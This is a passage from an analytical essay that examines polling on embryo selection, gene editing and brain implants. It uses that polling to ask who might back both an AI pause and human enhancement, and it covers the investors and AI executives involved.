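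Neither 2018 poll asked about embryo selection, which parents can already buy. EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports a newer YouGov survey. The online sample of 1,100 included extra adults aged 18 to 45, and the margin of error was 4.5 points. Four in five respondents had at least some concerns about how embryo screening could be used.

EPPC commissioned the survey and wants lawmakers to ban tests that predict an embryo's intelligence, or limit their sale. The headline figure, that four in five respondents had "some concerns", is weak evidence for a ban, because even a couple who had bought a test might have some concerns about how other people would use it. For the same reason, it is not comparable to the 69 per cent who opposed editing for intelligence. EPPC's statement that only a small minority want to use the tests is stronger evidence, but EPPC expects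 that minority to grow if the tests become cheaper and more accepted.

EPPC is closer to the AI coalition than its statement on screening suggests. Its president, Ryan Anderson, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and is listed among its individual endorsers below the Future of Life Institute's poll. He endorsed it in his own name, so this doesn't commit EPPC, but it makes him influential in both campaigns.

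### Brain implants

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a November 2021 survey that asked about enhancing adults. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster and more accurately would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent thought it would be a good idea, and the rest were unsure. Implants are evidently unpopular even though they avoid the religious objections about embryos and about choosing a child's traits.

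Polls find more support for medical implants than for enhancement. Pew Research Center's *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* found that 77 per cent favoured chips that would help paralysed people to move and 64 per cent favoured chips for age-related mental decline. Fifty-nine per cent said enhancement would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, and 53 per cent if no surgery were needed. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll, 56 per cent favoured editing an adult's genes to prevent or cure disease and 17 per cent opposed it. A company that started with treatments for patients would therefore have public support at the outset.

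Pew Research Center found that 59 per cent of the public thought brain chips would probably or definitely lead to innovation and problem-solving. Only 24 per cent thought the chips would improve people's decisions, while 31 per cent thought they would make them worse. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on people who are better at noticing their own errors. A public that expects enhancement to make people more inventive without improving their judgement may not want to trust enhanced people with superintelligence.

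Many people also share critics' worries about the social effects of enhancement. In Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby’s genes* (2022), 73 per cent expected most parents to feel pressure to edit their babies' genes for health if the practice became widespread, and 55 per cent expected it to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans. These questions were about disease, and parents would probably compete harder over intelligence.

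### Religion makes a difference, but not to the majority

Funk and Hefferon found that approval of every use of gene editing fell as religious commitment rose. Pew counts people as highly committed if they pray daily, attend services at least weekly and call religion very important. People with low commitment seldom or never pray or attend services, and they call religion unimportant.

| Share who called it appropriate in 2018 | High commitment | Medium | Low |
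|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 57% | 72% | 82% |
| Reducing the risk of serious disease later in life | 46% | 58% | 73% |
| Making the baby more intelligent | 6% | 18% | 28% |
| Editing, if scientists had to test it on human embryos | 11% | 29% | 55% |

More and less religious people have opposite majorities on embryo testing, but most of both groups oppose editing for intelligence. Even among the least religious, 72 per cent said it would take technology too far. The belief that embryos are persons therefore cannot explain most of the opposition to enhancement. A method that spared every embryo would remove an important religious objection, but a large majority of secular people would still oppose it.

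Churchgoers' views don't always match their leaders'. Catholic teaching on IVF is stricter than the Southern Baptists', yet 30 per cent of Catholics accepted gene editing that required embryo testing, compared with 11 per cent of white evangelicals. Approval also varies with religious commitment within a tradition. Among all evangelicals in the same survey, 5 per cent of the highly committed and 14 per cent of the moderately committed approved of editing for intelligence, according to Christianity Today.

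The pattern was similar in 2021. In Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* (2022), 81 per cent of highly religious people said widespread use of brain chips would meddle with nature and cross a line. People with low religious commitment split 50 to 49. On editing babies to reduce disease, 72 per cent of white evangelicals thought it would cross a line, compared with 57 per cent of Black Protestants and 51 per cent of Catholics. Pew interviewed too few Jews and Muslims to report their views separately, so the survey cannot show whether the more permissive Jewish and Muslim teachings on embryos make ordinary believers more willing to accept enhancement.

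### Party divides people more on regulation than on enhancement

Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI. Labow reports that 76 per cent of Democrats thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 89 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Trump's chose the vision with more human control.

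In 2021 Republicans were the more worried party. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that 45 per cent of them felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31 per cent of Democrats. The question was different, so the figures don't measure a change precisely. One possible reason for the switch is that people now associate AI with a Republican president who resists slowing it down. If so, the parties could switch again when the presidency does, which is a serious risk for a halt that has to outlast several presidents.

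The parties differ much less on enhancement. AP-NORC's *Human Genetic Engineering*, a summary of the December 2018 poll, reports strong opposition to altering capabilities regardless of party, education or religious preference. Republicans were particularly opposed to government funding to develop gene editing. In its summary of its 2025 survey, EPPC gives no separate figures for Trump and Harris voters and says only that "commonsense regulations" could win support across demographic groups.

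The parties differ more over what government should do. When Pew Research Center asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating brain chips or not far enough, 62 per cent of Republicans said too far and 64 per cent of Democrats said not far enough. The politicians most willing to restrain AI may therefore also be willing to restrain enhancement, while some Republicans who dislike enhancement may not want the government to forbid it.

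### How many people hold both views?

Pew's 2021 survey comes closest to answering this question because it covered both AI and human enhancement. It surveyed 10,260 people between 1 and 7 November, with a margin of error of 1.6 points (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022, *Methodology*). But Pew divided the questions between separate forms, and only 5,107 people answered the enhancement questions that it analysed by religion. Its chapters on AI, brain chips and gene editing cover each subject separately and don't give the number of people who both worried about AI and rejected enhancement. Pew lists the data set on its website, so a researcher could count them if the same people answered both sets of questions.

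Some results in the chapters hint that wariness of AI and wariness of enhancement go together. Women were more likely than men to worry about AI that could diagnose medical problems (43 per cent to 27) and to call widespread brain chips a bad idea (61 per cent to 50). People without a bachelor's degree were more often concerned than excited about AI, and people with no education beyond high school were more negative than positive about editing babies to reduce disease. However, these are group figures, so they don't show whether the same people held both attitudes.

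Separate polls can still show the minimum and maximum number of people who hold both views. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 64 think AI is developing too fast and 70 oppose editing embryos for intelligence. That makes 134 opinions among 100 people, so at least 34 people must hold both. No more than 64 can hold both, because only 64 think AI is developing too fast. So between 0 and 30 people think AI is developing too fast but do not oppose editing embryos for intelligence.

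If a share *a* of the public holds one view and a share *b* holds another, the share holding both lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). The next table applies this to the 64 per cent who told AP-NORC in 2026 that AI was moving too fast.

| View of editing embryos for intelligence, 2018 | Share with this view | Share who could also think AI is too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose it (AP-NORC) | 69% | 33–64% |
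| Think it takes technology too far (Funk and Hefferon) | 80% | 44–64% |
| Favour it (AP-NORC) | 12% | 0–12% |
| Think it appropriate (Funk and Hefferon) | 19% | 0–19% |
| Favour it or are neutral (AP-NORC) | 31% | 0–31% |

On these figures, at most 12 to 19 per cent of Americans both think AI is moving too fast and approve of editing for intelligence. If the two opinions were unrelated, the AP-NORC figures would put the share at about 8 per cent. Fewer people must be willing to work for both halves of the plan, since many who think AI is moving too fast do not want it halted. But counting neutral respondents raises the upper limit to 31 per cent, and an alliance could appeal to these respondents by asking them only to tolerate enhancement.

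The range of possible overlap is much narrower among very religious people, because 93 per cent of them said that editing for intelligence would take technology too far. If 64 per cent of them also thought AI was moving too fast, at least 57 per cent would hold both views, and at most 7 per cent would think AI was moving too fast without objecting to editing. A very religious person who joined a coalition for AI restraint would therefore be very likely to dislike enhancement.

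These ranges are rough. With sampling error alone, the share of people who both oppose editing and think AI is moving too fast could be anywhere from about 26 to 67 per cent, rather than 33 to 64. The choice of poll matters as much, since Pew's stricter question raises the lower limit from 33 to 44. The rule also assumes that both figures describe the same public at the same time, but nearly eight years separate the polls. In that time, some respondents died, millions of younger people became adults, companies began to sell predictions of embryos' intelligence, and chatbots became part of ordinary life.

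When a pollster asks the same people both questions, the rule gives firmer results.

| Survey | One view | Another view | Share who must hold both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2018 | Editing is appropriate to treat serious disease at birth (72%) | Editing for intelligence goes too far (80%) | At least 52% |
| Pew, 2018 | Editing is appropriate to treat serious disease at birth (72%) | Testing it on embryos goes too far (65%) | At least 37% |
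| AP-NORC, 2026 | AI is developing too fast (64%) | Innovation should be a high priority in AI policy (about half) | At least about 14% |
| Pew, 2021 | Widespread brain chips would cross a line (63%) | The greater worry is too much regulation of them (47%) | At least 10% |

A majority of Americans in 2018 thus accepted germline editing as medicine but rejected it as a way to raise intelligence. More than a third accepted the medical use but rejected research that scientists would very probably need to develop it. People who accept only the medical use might well add to the medical demand that Benson-Tilsen is counting on, but they would have reason to object if developers later used the technology to raise intelligence.

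The 10 per cent in the last row matter most for a coalition. They think widespread brain chips would cross a moral line, yet they worry more about government going too far in regulating the chips than about it not going far enough. Some would probably still vote for a ban if a politician proposed one, but they are the most likely to disapprove of enhancement without trying to restrict it.

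## How firm is public opposition to enhancement?

Most Americans reject editing a child for intelligence when a pollster asks about it in general. They are much more receptive to embryo selection when researchers ask them to imagine choosing among their own embryos during IVF. Opposition to embryo selection is therefore weaker than the polls on editing suggest. But Americans have not become more accepting of editing for intelligence over several decades, and people who would use a technology will not necessarily vote or campaign to keep it legal.

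### Choosing between two embryos

People who don't want genetic information about an embryo may still act on it once they have it. Edmond Awad of the University of Exeter led a study of this possibility, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 and summarised in the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos*. The team recruited 1,467 American adults, with quotas to match the population. It asked 735 whether they would test embryos for four attributes. It gave the other 732 genetic information about pairs of embryos and asked them to choose one from each pair.

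| Attribute | Share who would test for it | How much less often people picked an embryo with an above-average chance of it |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

On average, 61 per cent would test for the two non-medical traits, low IQ and antisocial behaviour, only about 6 points fewer than for the two medical conditions. When people had to choose, they avoided low IQ almost as strongly as heart disease and much more strongly than poor vision. Awad calls this "deliberate ignorance", meaning that people feel uneasy about asking for the information but use it when they have it. However, different people answered the two questions, so the study doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves.

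A gap of 32 points can also arise when most people have no preference. Suppose 100 people choose between two embryos that differ only in their chance of low IQ, and 66 pick the one with the average chance. The gap is 66 minus 34, or 32 points. The same result would follow if 32 people cared about IQ and the other 68 tossed a coin. The study is good evidence that people treat low IQ much as they treat heart disease, but weaker evidence that most people would select against either.

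The study's senior author, Julian Savulescu, is an ethicist who has long defended embryo selection. He concludes that rules separating medical from non-medical uses do not match how people choose. The journal accepted the design before the team collected any data, so his views could not have changed the analysis afterwards. The team also reported that two of its seven hypotheses failed. A parallel study of 623 adults in China produced the same pattern with slightly larger gaps.

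The team acknowledges that the scenarios made the predictions look more reliable than they are. The scenarios presented every attribute in the same simple format, although predictions of cognitive ability are much weaker among siblings than that format implied. A couple who knew how uncertain a predicted IQ score was might give it less weight than the risk of heart disease.

### A slightly better chance of a good college

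Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) measured willingness to use enhancement when the benefit is small. In January 2022 they surveyed 6,823 Americans, asking each about one of three services: polygenic screening of embryos, gene editing, or a course for the SAT, a college admissions test. Each service would raise a child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3 to 5 per cent. They told respondents to assume that the service was free. Respondents asked about either genetic service were also to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF.

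| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of using it | Share more than 50% likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |

About a quarter of respondents either thought the SAT course was wrong or weren't sure, so some of the reluctance about embryos may reflect dislike of gaming college admissions, or ordinary survey noise.

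Meyer and colleagues also told half of each group that 1 in 10 people in their position used the service, and the other half that 9 in 10 did. The higher figure raised the average likelihood of using screening by 5 points and of using editing by 4. At that rate, 16 more people would have to use screening to make one more person willing, which is too weak to turn a niche product into a norm. But a sentence in a questionnaire probably puts less pressure on parents than a classroom full of selected children would, so the experiment doesn't refute Camosy's prediction of "soft compulsion".

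The assumption that everyone is already having IVF matters more. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found that 82 per cent of Americans would be at least slightly interested in screening if they were already having IVF, but only 30 per cent would probably or definitely have IVF in order to get it. If the cost of IVF were covered, interested respondents would pay a median of $1,000 for screening, whereas Orchid Health charges $2,500 per embryo. At today's prices, far fewer people would buy screening than the 38 per cent in the table.

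### Why the answers range from 12 to 65 per cent

The survey by Furrer and colleagues covered about 1,430 people who had watched a short explanation of polygenic screening and passed a comprehension test. Seventy-two per cent approved of the screening in general. When it came to choosing an embryo, 77 per cent approved of using it to avoid physical illness and 72 per cent to avoid psychiatric illness, but only 36 per cent approved of selecting for behavioural traits and 30 per cent for physical ones. Intelligence was the most popular behavioural trait, with 37 per cent in favour of screening for it, 23 per cent unsure and about 41 per cent against.

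Surveys that mention intelligence or something close to it have therefore produced very different figures.

| Survey | Favourable answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 2018 | Favours editing embryos to change intelligence or athletic talent | 12% |
| Meyer and colleagues | Would probably use free, safe editing to improve a child's college prospects | 28% |
| Furrer and colleagues | Approves of screening embryos for intelligence | 37% |
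| Meyer and colleagues | Would probably use free, safe screening to improve a child's college prospects | 38% |
| University of Oxford | Would test embryos for low IQ | 65% |

The two figures from Meyer and colleagues give the cleanest comparison, because the survey randomly assigned each respondent one technology. The share who said they would use editing was ten percentage points lower than the share who would use screening, even though both groups were told to assume the technology was safe. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since the questionnaire presented screening as already available to buy and editing as a future technology.

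Approving of a practice also differs from wanting it for oneself. People who are asked whether they approve think about what everyone might do, whereas a prospective user thinks about one child. Meyer and colleagues point out that a person could want a more equal society and still choose a technology that makes it less equal. Conversely, many people who approve of screening would not have IVF to get it.

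Differences in wording probably explain much of the largest jump in the table, as Awad's team suggests. The team asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier researchers had asked about seeking high IQ. For a couple with two embryos, avoiding the lower score and choosing the higher one are the same act. But "low IQ" suggests a disability, so avoiding it sounds like medicine. The pause-and-enhance plan is meant to produce extremely high intelligence, so the 37 per cent figure is a better guide to public support for it than the 65 per cent.

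Finally, the surveys drew on different people. Awad's team and Furrer's both used Prolific, an online panel. Liberals made up 57 per cent of Furrer's respondents, but correcting for political ideology made little difference to approval. Approval was much lower among experts. Of the 152 American fertility specialists surveyed in *Survey of U.S. reproductive medicine clinicians’ attitudes on polygenic embryo screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2025), 12 per cent approved of polygenic screening, 46 per cent disapproved and the rest were uncertain. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, warns that the public's high approval may reflect first impressions.

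An experiment suggests that considering the possible problems with screening lowers approval of it, mainly by making people unsure rather than opposed. Furrer and colleagues asked a separate sample of 192 people to rate 13 such problems, including eugenics and false expectations, either before or after the other questions. Approval was 43 per cent among those who rated the problems first, compared with 71 per cent among those who rated them afterwards. The share who were unsure was 43 per cent instead of 19, while the share who disapproved was 14 per cent instead of 10, a difference of three people. A long campaign with better arguments might shift opinion more than a list of problems could.

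Many people with strong concerns would still allow screening. In the main sample, more than half were very or extremely concerned that screening would promote eugenics, yet 78 per cent said they would vote to allow it and 11 per cent to forbid it.

### Did Americans change their minds about IVF?

Defenders of new reproductive technologies often point to IVF. Reason's *Americans Afraid of Genome-Editing to Cure Sick Kids* reports that a 1969 Harris poll found most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in July 1978, and within weeks 60 per cent of Americans favoured the procedure. Meyer and colleagues call this a "sharp turn" and warn against assuming that embryo screening will stay on the fringe.

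The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* disputes this story and accuses commentators of rewriting history, because the public greeted the birth with "fascination and approval". That is true of 1978, but it doesn't show what people thought in 1969. The size of the change is uncertain because the pollsters asked different questions. The earlier poll asked about God's will, before any IVF baby had been born. Gallup later told respondents that IVF would let a husband and wife have a child they couldn't otherwise have.

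The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) reprints the original results of a Harris poll of 1,501 American women, conducted in the same week as Gallup's. Of these women, 52 per cent approved of IVF, 24 per cent disapproved and 24 per cent were unsure, but 85 per cent thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. So at least 33 per cent tolerated its use by infertile married couples without saying they approved of it.

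Many of them had reason to sympathise. Twenty-eight per cent of the women had tried unsuccessfully for a year to become pregnant or had heard from a doctor that they would have trouble. Nobody needs an exceptionally intelligent child in the way an infertile couple needs help to have any child. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that everyone needs somebody to solve AI safety, but a couple deciding whether to have IVF is unlikely to feel that shared need as their own.

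Louise Brown was also evidence that anyone could understand. Critics could warn before her birth that IVF would produce damaged children, but then people saw a healthy one. A healthy baby from a selected embryo might similarly calm fears about safety, but a gain of a few IQ points would be impossible to see in one child, even after she grew up, because nobody would know how she would have scored without it. Advocates would need a large gain, or careful studies of many children over many years, to convince a sceptical public that selection works.

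Approval of IVF started high and has kept rising. In Australia, it rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. In a May 2024 Gallup poll reported by Illinois Baptist, 82 per cent of Americans and 63 per cent of weekly churchgoers called IVF morally acceptable.

Americans seem to have grown much less used to discarding embryos than to IVF itself. In the 1978 Harris poll, 45 per cent of women would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 40 per cent would not. In the 2024 poll, 49 per cent approved of destroying unused frozen embryos. The questions and samples differ, so the figures cannot measure a trend precisely, but more than four decades of IVF have not produced a clear majority on discarding embryos, a practice that embryo selection depends on.

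Although the women surveyed in 1978 generally accepted IVF, 69 per cent would not have wanted to choose their baby's characteristics, while 27 per cent would.

### Where opinion has not softened

Reproductive cloning is the clearest case of lasting opposition. According to Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, 7 per cent of Americans called human cloning morally acceptable in 2001 and 8 per cent did in 2025. The figure peaked at 16 per cent in 2018, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *CGS Summary of Public Opinion Polls*. In May 2026 cloning humans was still among the least accepted behaviours Gallup asks about.

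People were slightly more willing to accept cloning for a medical purpose. Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998) reports that 33 per cent approved of cloning embryos to improve infertile couples' chances of conceiving, compared with 13 per cent for giving parents a later twin. Even so, 63 per cent opposed cloning embryos for infertile couples. By contrast, Gallup found in 2002 that 59 per cent favoured cloning organs for transplants, so people seem to object more to creating a cloned child than to the laboratory technique.

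Cloning is an imperfect test because the public has never seen a healthy cloned baby. But scientists have cloned animals since Dolly the sheep, and people have not become more accepting of the practice as it has grown familiar. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 27 per cent called animal cloning acceptable in 2026, the lowest share since Gallup first asked in 2001.

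Support for genetic changes to improve intelligence has not grown either, and may have fallen. In 1986, 44 per cent of Americans approved of scientists changing human cells to improve the intelligence that children would inherit, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *America* (1990). March of Dimes/Harris Research's *America* (1992) put the share at 42 per cent. When Pew asked about changing a baby's genes to make the baby more intelligent, approval was much lower and changed little over six years, at 15 per cent in 2014, 19 per cent in 2018 and 17 per cent in a survey that ended in early 2020. The difference in wording may explain much of the drop after 1992, because changing a baby sounds more alarming than changing cells.

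Embryo screening has no comparable record, because researchers have only recently begun to ask about it. The willingness that Meyer's and Awad's teams found could be the start of a shift, or people may have felt this way all along.

### Users, voters and campaigners

People's willingness to use a technology protects it politically less than the surveys might suggest. A couple who want embryo screening need it only briefly, may be able to travel to another state for it, and have little reason to care about the law once they have their children. They may also prefer not to tell their neighbours. Opponents who see selection as killing embryos or reviving eugenics have a reason to act as long as the practice continues. The Center for Genetics and Society observes in its summary of cloning polls that opponents hold their views more strongly than supporters do.

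If Furrer's voting figures held across the country, about seven people would vote to allow polygenic screening for each person who would vote to forbid it. But if opponents were more than seven times as likely as supporters to choose a candidate on this issue alone, a legislator would lose more votes by defending screening than by banning it. Such a difference is quite possible when most supporters have never thought about the subject before a researcher raises it.

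Many people have no firm view. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a quarter of adults favoured making it illegal to destroy embryos created through IVF, about a third opposed it, and four in ten did neither. This last group would probably tolerate embryo selection, but they might tolerate a ban just as easily. Their indifference makes existing law easier to keep, which helps both companies that already sell embryo selection and opponents who want to keep the rider on embryo editing.

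Selection for intelligence has even less protection from a ban than screening in general. Furrer's respondents were almost evenly split on it, with slightly more opposed. A state that banned every polygenic test would anger IVF patients and the large majority of people who approve of screening for disease. If it banned only the intelligence score, as EPPC would like, parents could still screen for heart disease and schizophrenia, and few voters would lose anything they had planned to use.

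## Why do many backers of enhancement oppose an AI pause, and who supports both?

A ban on intelligence scores would mainly hurt the companies that sell them and those companies' investors, who are the richest supporters of human enhancement. Several of these investors also have large stakes in AI and have argued publicly against restraining it. Far fewer people openly want both a halt to AI and more intelligent humans, and they have much less money.

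### Why a pause can look like the greater danger

Technologists who favour enhancement but oppose an AI pause usually combine some of four arguments: stopping a technology leads to avoidable deaths, bans entrench state power, AI will itself deliver the advances in biology, and rivals will not stop.

The philosopher Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist group, wrote a careful version of the general view in 2004. His "proactionary principle" came out of an online summit the institute held in response to a report on enhancement by Leon Kass's bioethics council. Under strict forms of the precautionary principle, people should not introduce a technology until they can show it is safe. More instead put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. He argued that they should count the benefits people would lose, judge the risks by science rather than popular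 fear, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probability and size of the harm.

More's principle permits an AI halt, because forbidding superintelligence is proportionate if it would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky, who took part in the extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, could accept every clause of the principle and still want superintelligence banned. He agrees with most transhumanists that people should generally be free to invent, but he thinks superintelligence is more dangerous than they do.

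Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented was "a form of murder". He listed the precautionary principle and the idea of existential risk among his enemies.

Whether Andreessen is right depends on how long a pause would last and how much it would lower the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. About 0.7 per cent of humanity would then die because of a one-year pause, so the pause would be worth having if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. A 20-year pause would have to lower the risk by about 15 points. Yudkowsky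 and Soares think a halt would lower it by much more. Someone who puts the whole risk at 5 per cent should reject a 20-year pause on these assumptions, but might accept a short one. The case for waiting would be stronger if we counted future generations or assumed that AI would not cure everything at once.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Founders Fund, worries more about government. In his 2025 lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, he warned of a ruler who would gain power worldwide by promising to protect people from catastrophe. He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the kind of person he had in mind. Thiel had once helped fund MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

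A worldwide AI halt would need more international enforcement than most regulations do. At first it might intrude on very few people, since inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centres. But better chips and algorithms would let developers do dangerous work on less hardware, and over 20 years inspectors might have to watch many more computers. Distrust of such state power is also a reason to leave enhancement to parents, because governments have used power over reproduction to sterilise people. A libertarian who opposes both an AI halt and a ban on embryo selection is therefore consistent. But a company or government that controlled superintelligence could also dominate everyone else, which is a weakness in the libertarian position.

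Other technologists think the plan has its steps in the wrong order. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. If so, the quickest way to enhance people would be to build the AI first. One reader of *New cause area* proposed this to Benson-Tilsen. The proposal works only if unenhanced people can make the AI safe, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. But the halt does have a drawback, since AI well short of superintelligence could help researchers find a safer way to edit cells. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow this, but a halt to all more capable AI would limit researchers to the models they already had.

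The claim about rivals is mostly about China. In another 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all. That risk is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone but a weaker one to a treaty, where it applies only if China would refuse to sign or would cheat. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar argument about genetics, wanting a liberal democracy to develop the technology first so that other countries have a good model to copy. He can consistently reject the same argument about AI if he thinks that uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it.

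A few people want enhancement so that humans can compete with machines instead of stopping them. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates with his wife Simone, told Mother Jones that humanity's "synthetic component" was putting a gun to the organic one and asking it to prove its worth. Elon Musk has offered a similar reason for Neuralink, his brain-implant company. They think faster AI makes enhancement more urgent, but they don't conclude that anyone should slow AI down.

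### Who pays for embryo screening and editing?

Investors in the embryo-screening company Orchid include Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Dylan Field of the design company Figma and Anne Wojcicki of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, according to The Information. Orchid screens for intellectual disability but says it doesn't screen for IQ. Thiel's Founders Fund led a $3.5 million early investment in Orchid's competitor Nucleus, which does predict IQ.

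Herasight, a third company, charges up to $50,000 and estimates an embryo's intelligence, height and longevity, according to Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* Its communications director, Jonathan Anomaly, told Mother Jones that looking at a predicted IQ score in isolation was "borderline nonsense". A 2019 paper in *Cell* estimated that choosing among five embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average.

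Investors who want to edit embryos have mostly backed Preventive, which raised nearly $30 million. Nucleus, which was founded to screen embryos and has money from Thiel's firm, is also moving towards editing them. It is paying for academic research on germline editing and hopes to sell the technology eventually, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

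These sums are small by the standards of AI. Al Majalla reports that American venture capitalists invested $496 million in fertility companies of all kinds in 2022, nearly double the 2019 figure, and that investment has since slowed. Mother Jones's figure of $36.5 billion for investment in genetic optimisation start-ups in 2024 can hardly be right, because common estimates put the entire world fertility market at $25 billion to $30 billion a year. The Mother Jones figure probably measures sales in a broader industry.

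Press lists of the investors should also be read with care. *Silicon Valley’s tech elite want to make superbabies. They shouldn’t* names Altman, Wojcicki and Thiel as backers of companies such as Orchid and Genomic Prediction without saying who backs which. *Tech Titans Investing Millions to Create Genetically Engineered Babies* (2025) adds Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, but groups people who fund research on editing with people who fund screening. Noor Siddiqui of Orchid and Cathy Tie of Origin Genomics both began their careers with grants that Thiel funded, but that doesn't necessarily mean he invested in their companies.

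Some of these investors have stated their views, which their investments alone don't reveal. Armstrong has described a future clinic that would make thousands of eggs from a client's blood or skin, screen the resulting embryos, edit the favourite and grow it in an artificial womb. He called this the "Gattaca stack", after a film about a society that despises people without selected genes. In September 2023 he wrote that AI should not be regulated. Thiel complained in a 2025 interview with *The New York Times* that transhumanism promised too little, and said that society should keep trying AI because the alternative was stagnation. His colleague at Founders Fund, Delian Asparouhov, rejects the charge of eugenics on the grounds that people already choose a partner. "If this is eugenics, then so is Hinge," he told *Al Majalla*, referring to the dating app. Andreessen's firm helped start Leading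 the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI laws.

It is harder to establish why the same people fund both technologies. Mother Jones argues that they want to be celebrated for saving humanity from a danger they created, and that slowing AI "would leave too many trillions on the table". The magazine inferred these motives, and the investors have not stated them. Financial interest probably shapes their views, but Armstrong made his fortune mainly from cryptocurrency and would object to AI regulation on principle anyway.

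Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that embryo editors' "sole purpose" is improving babies, although Preventive and Tie say they want only to prevent disease. He has reason to be suspicious, since most couples at risk can avoid a genetic disease by screening. But he is inferring other people's intentions, and Preventive's funders may sincerely want to prevent disease even if the work they fund also makes enhancement easier for others.

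### The AI executives who asked for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a global slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster 2026, *'Dario is right'*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories set aside years of feuds within nine hours.

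These statements undermine the technologists' case. Amodei, as much as almost anyone, expects AI to transform medicine, and he still wants to slow it down. The rivals who supposedly would never stop also said publicly that they would all prefer a slower race. But by 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting an industry split over a coordinated slowdown, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that putting the idea into practice would be harder.

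The executives also endorsed something far short of a two-decade pause. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted progress to slow enough for safety work to keep up, and expected that it would "still seem fast". He asked for independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Suppose that dangerous AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2031. If the companies halved their pace from the end of 2026, it would arrive at the end of 2036, when an enhanced child born in 2030 would be six.

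Reporters describe Altman's link to the embryo-editing company Preventive differently. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025), in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, said that he and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, both backed it. Fortune (2025) named only Mulherin. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* reconciles the two accounts, saying that Altman supports the company through his husband's investment. It quotes Mulherin saying that he cares about research that "helps people avoid disease" and that "Sam is supportive". So the money came from Altman's household, and the couple's stated reason is medical. Altman's early investment in polygenic screening was separate.

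Altman therefore supports enhancement at least financially, and since September he has spoken in favor of AI restraint. He loosely backs both, but not the pause-and-enhance plan. He runs a company that builds frontier AI, has not asked for a long halt, and in 2017 hoped people would merge with machines rather than hold AI back while a wiser generation grew up.

Musk also loosely supports both, but his record is longer and less steady. He signed the 2023 pause letter, then built his own AI laboratory, and later endorsed Amodei's call. He funds brain implants and, according to Al Majalla, has invested in fertility start-ups. *The Washington Post* reported that he had been a client of Orchid, an embryo-screening company. But he declines to lead the genetic project that Benson-Tilsen considers most promising, and has said that he avoided working in genetics because of what he called "the Hitler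 problem". An alliance that relied on him would have to consider that he built an AI laboratory after signing the pause letter.

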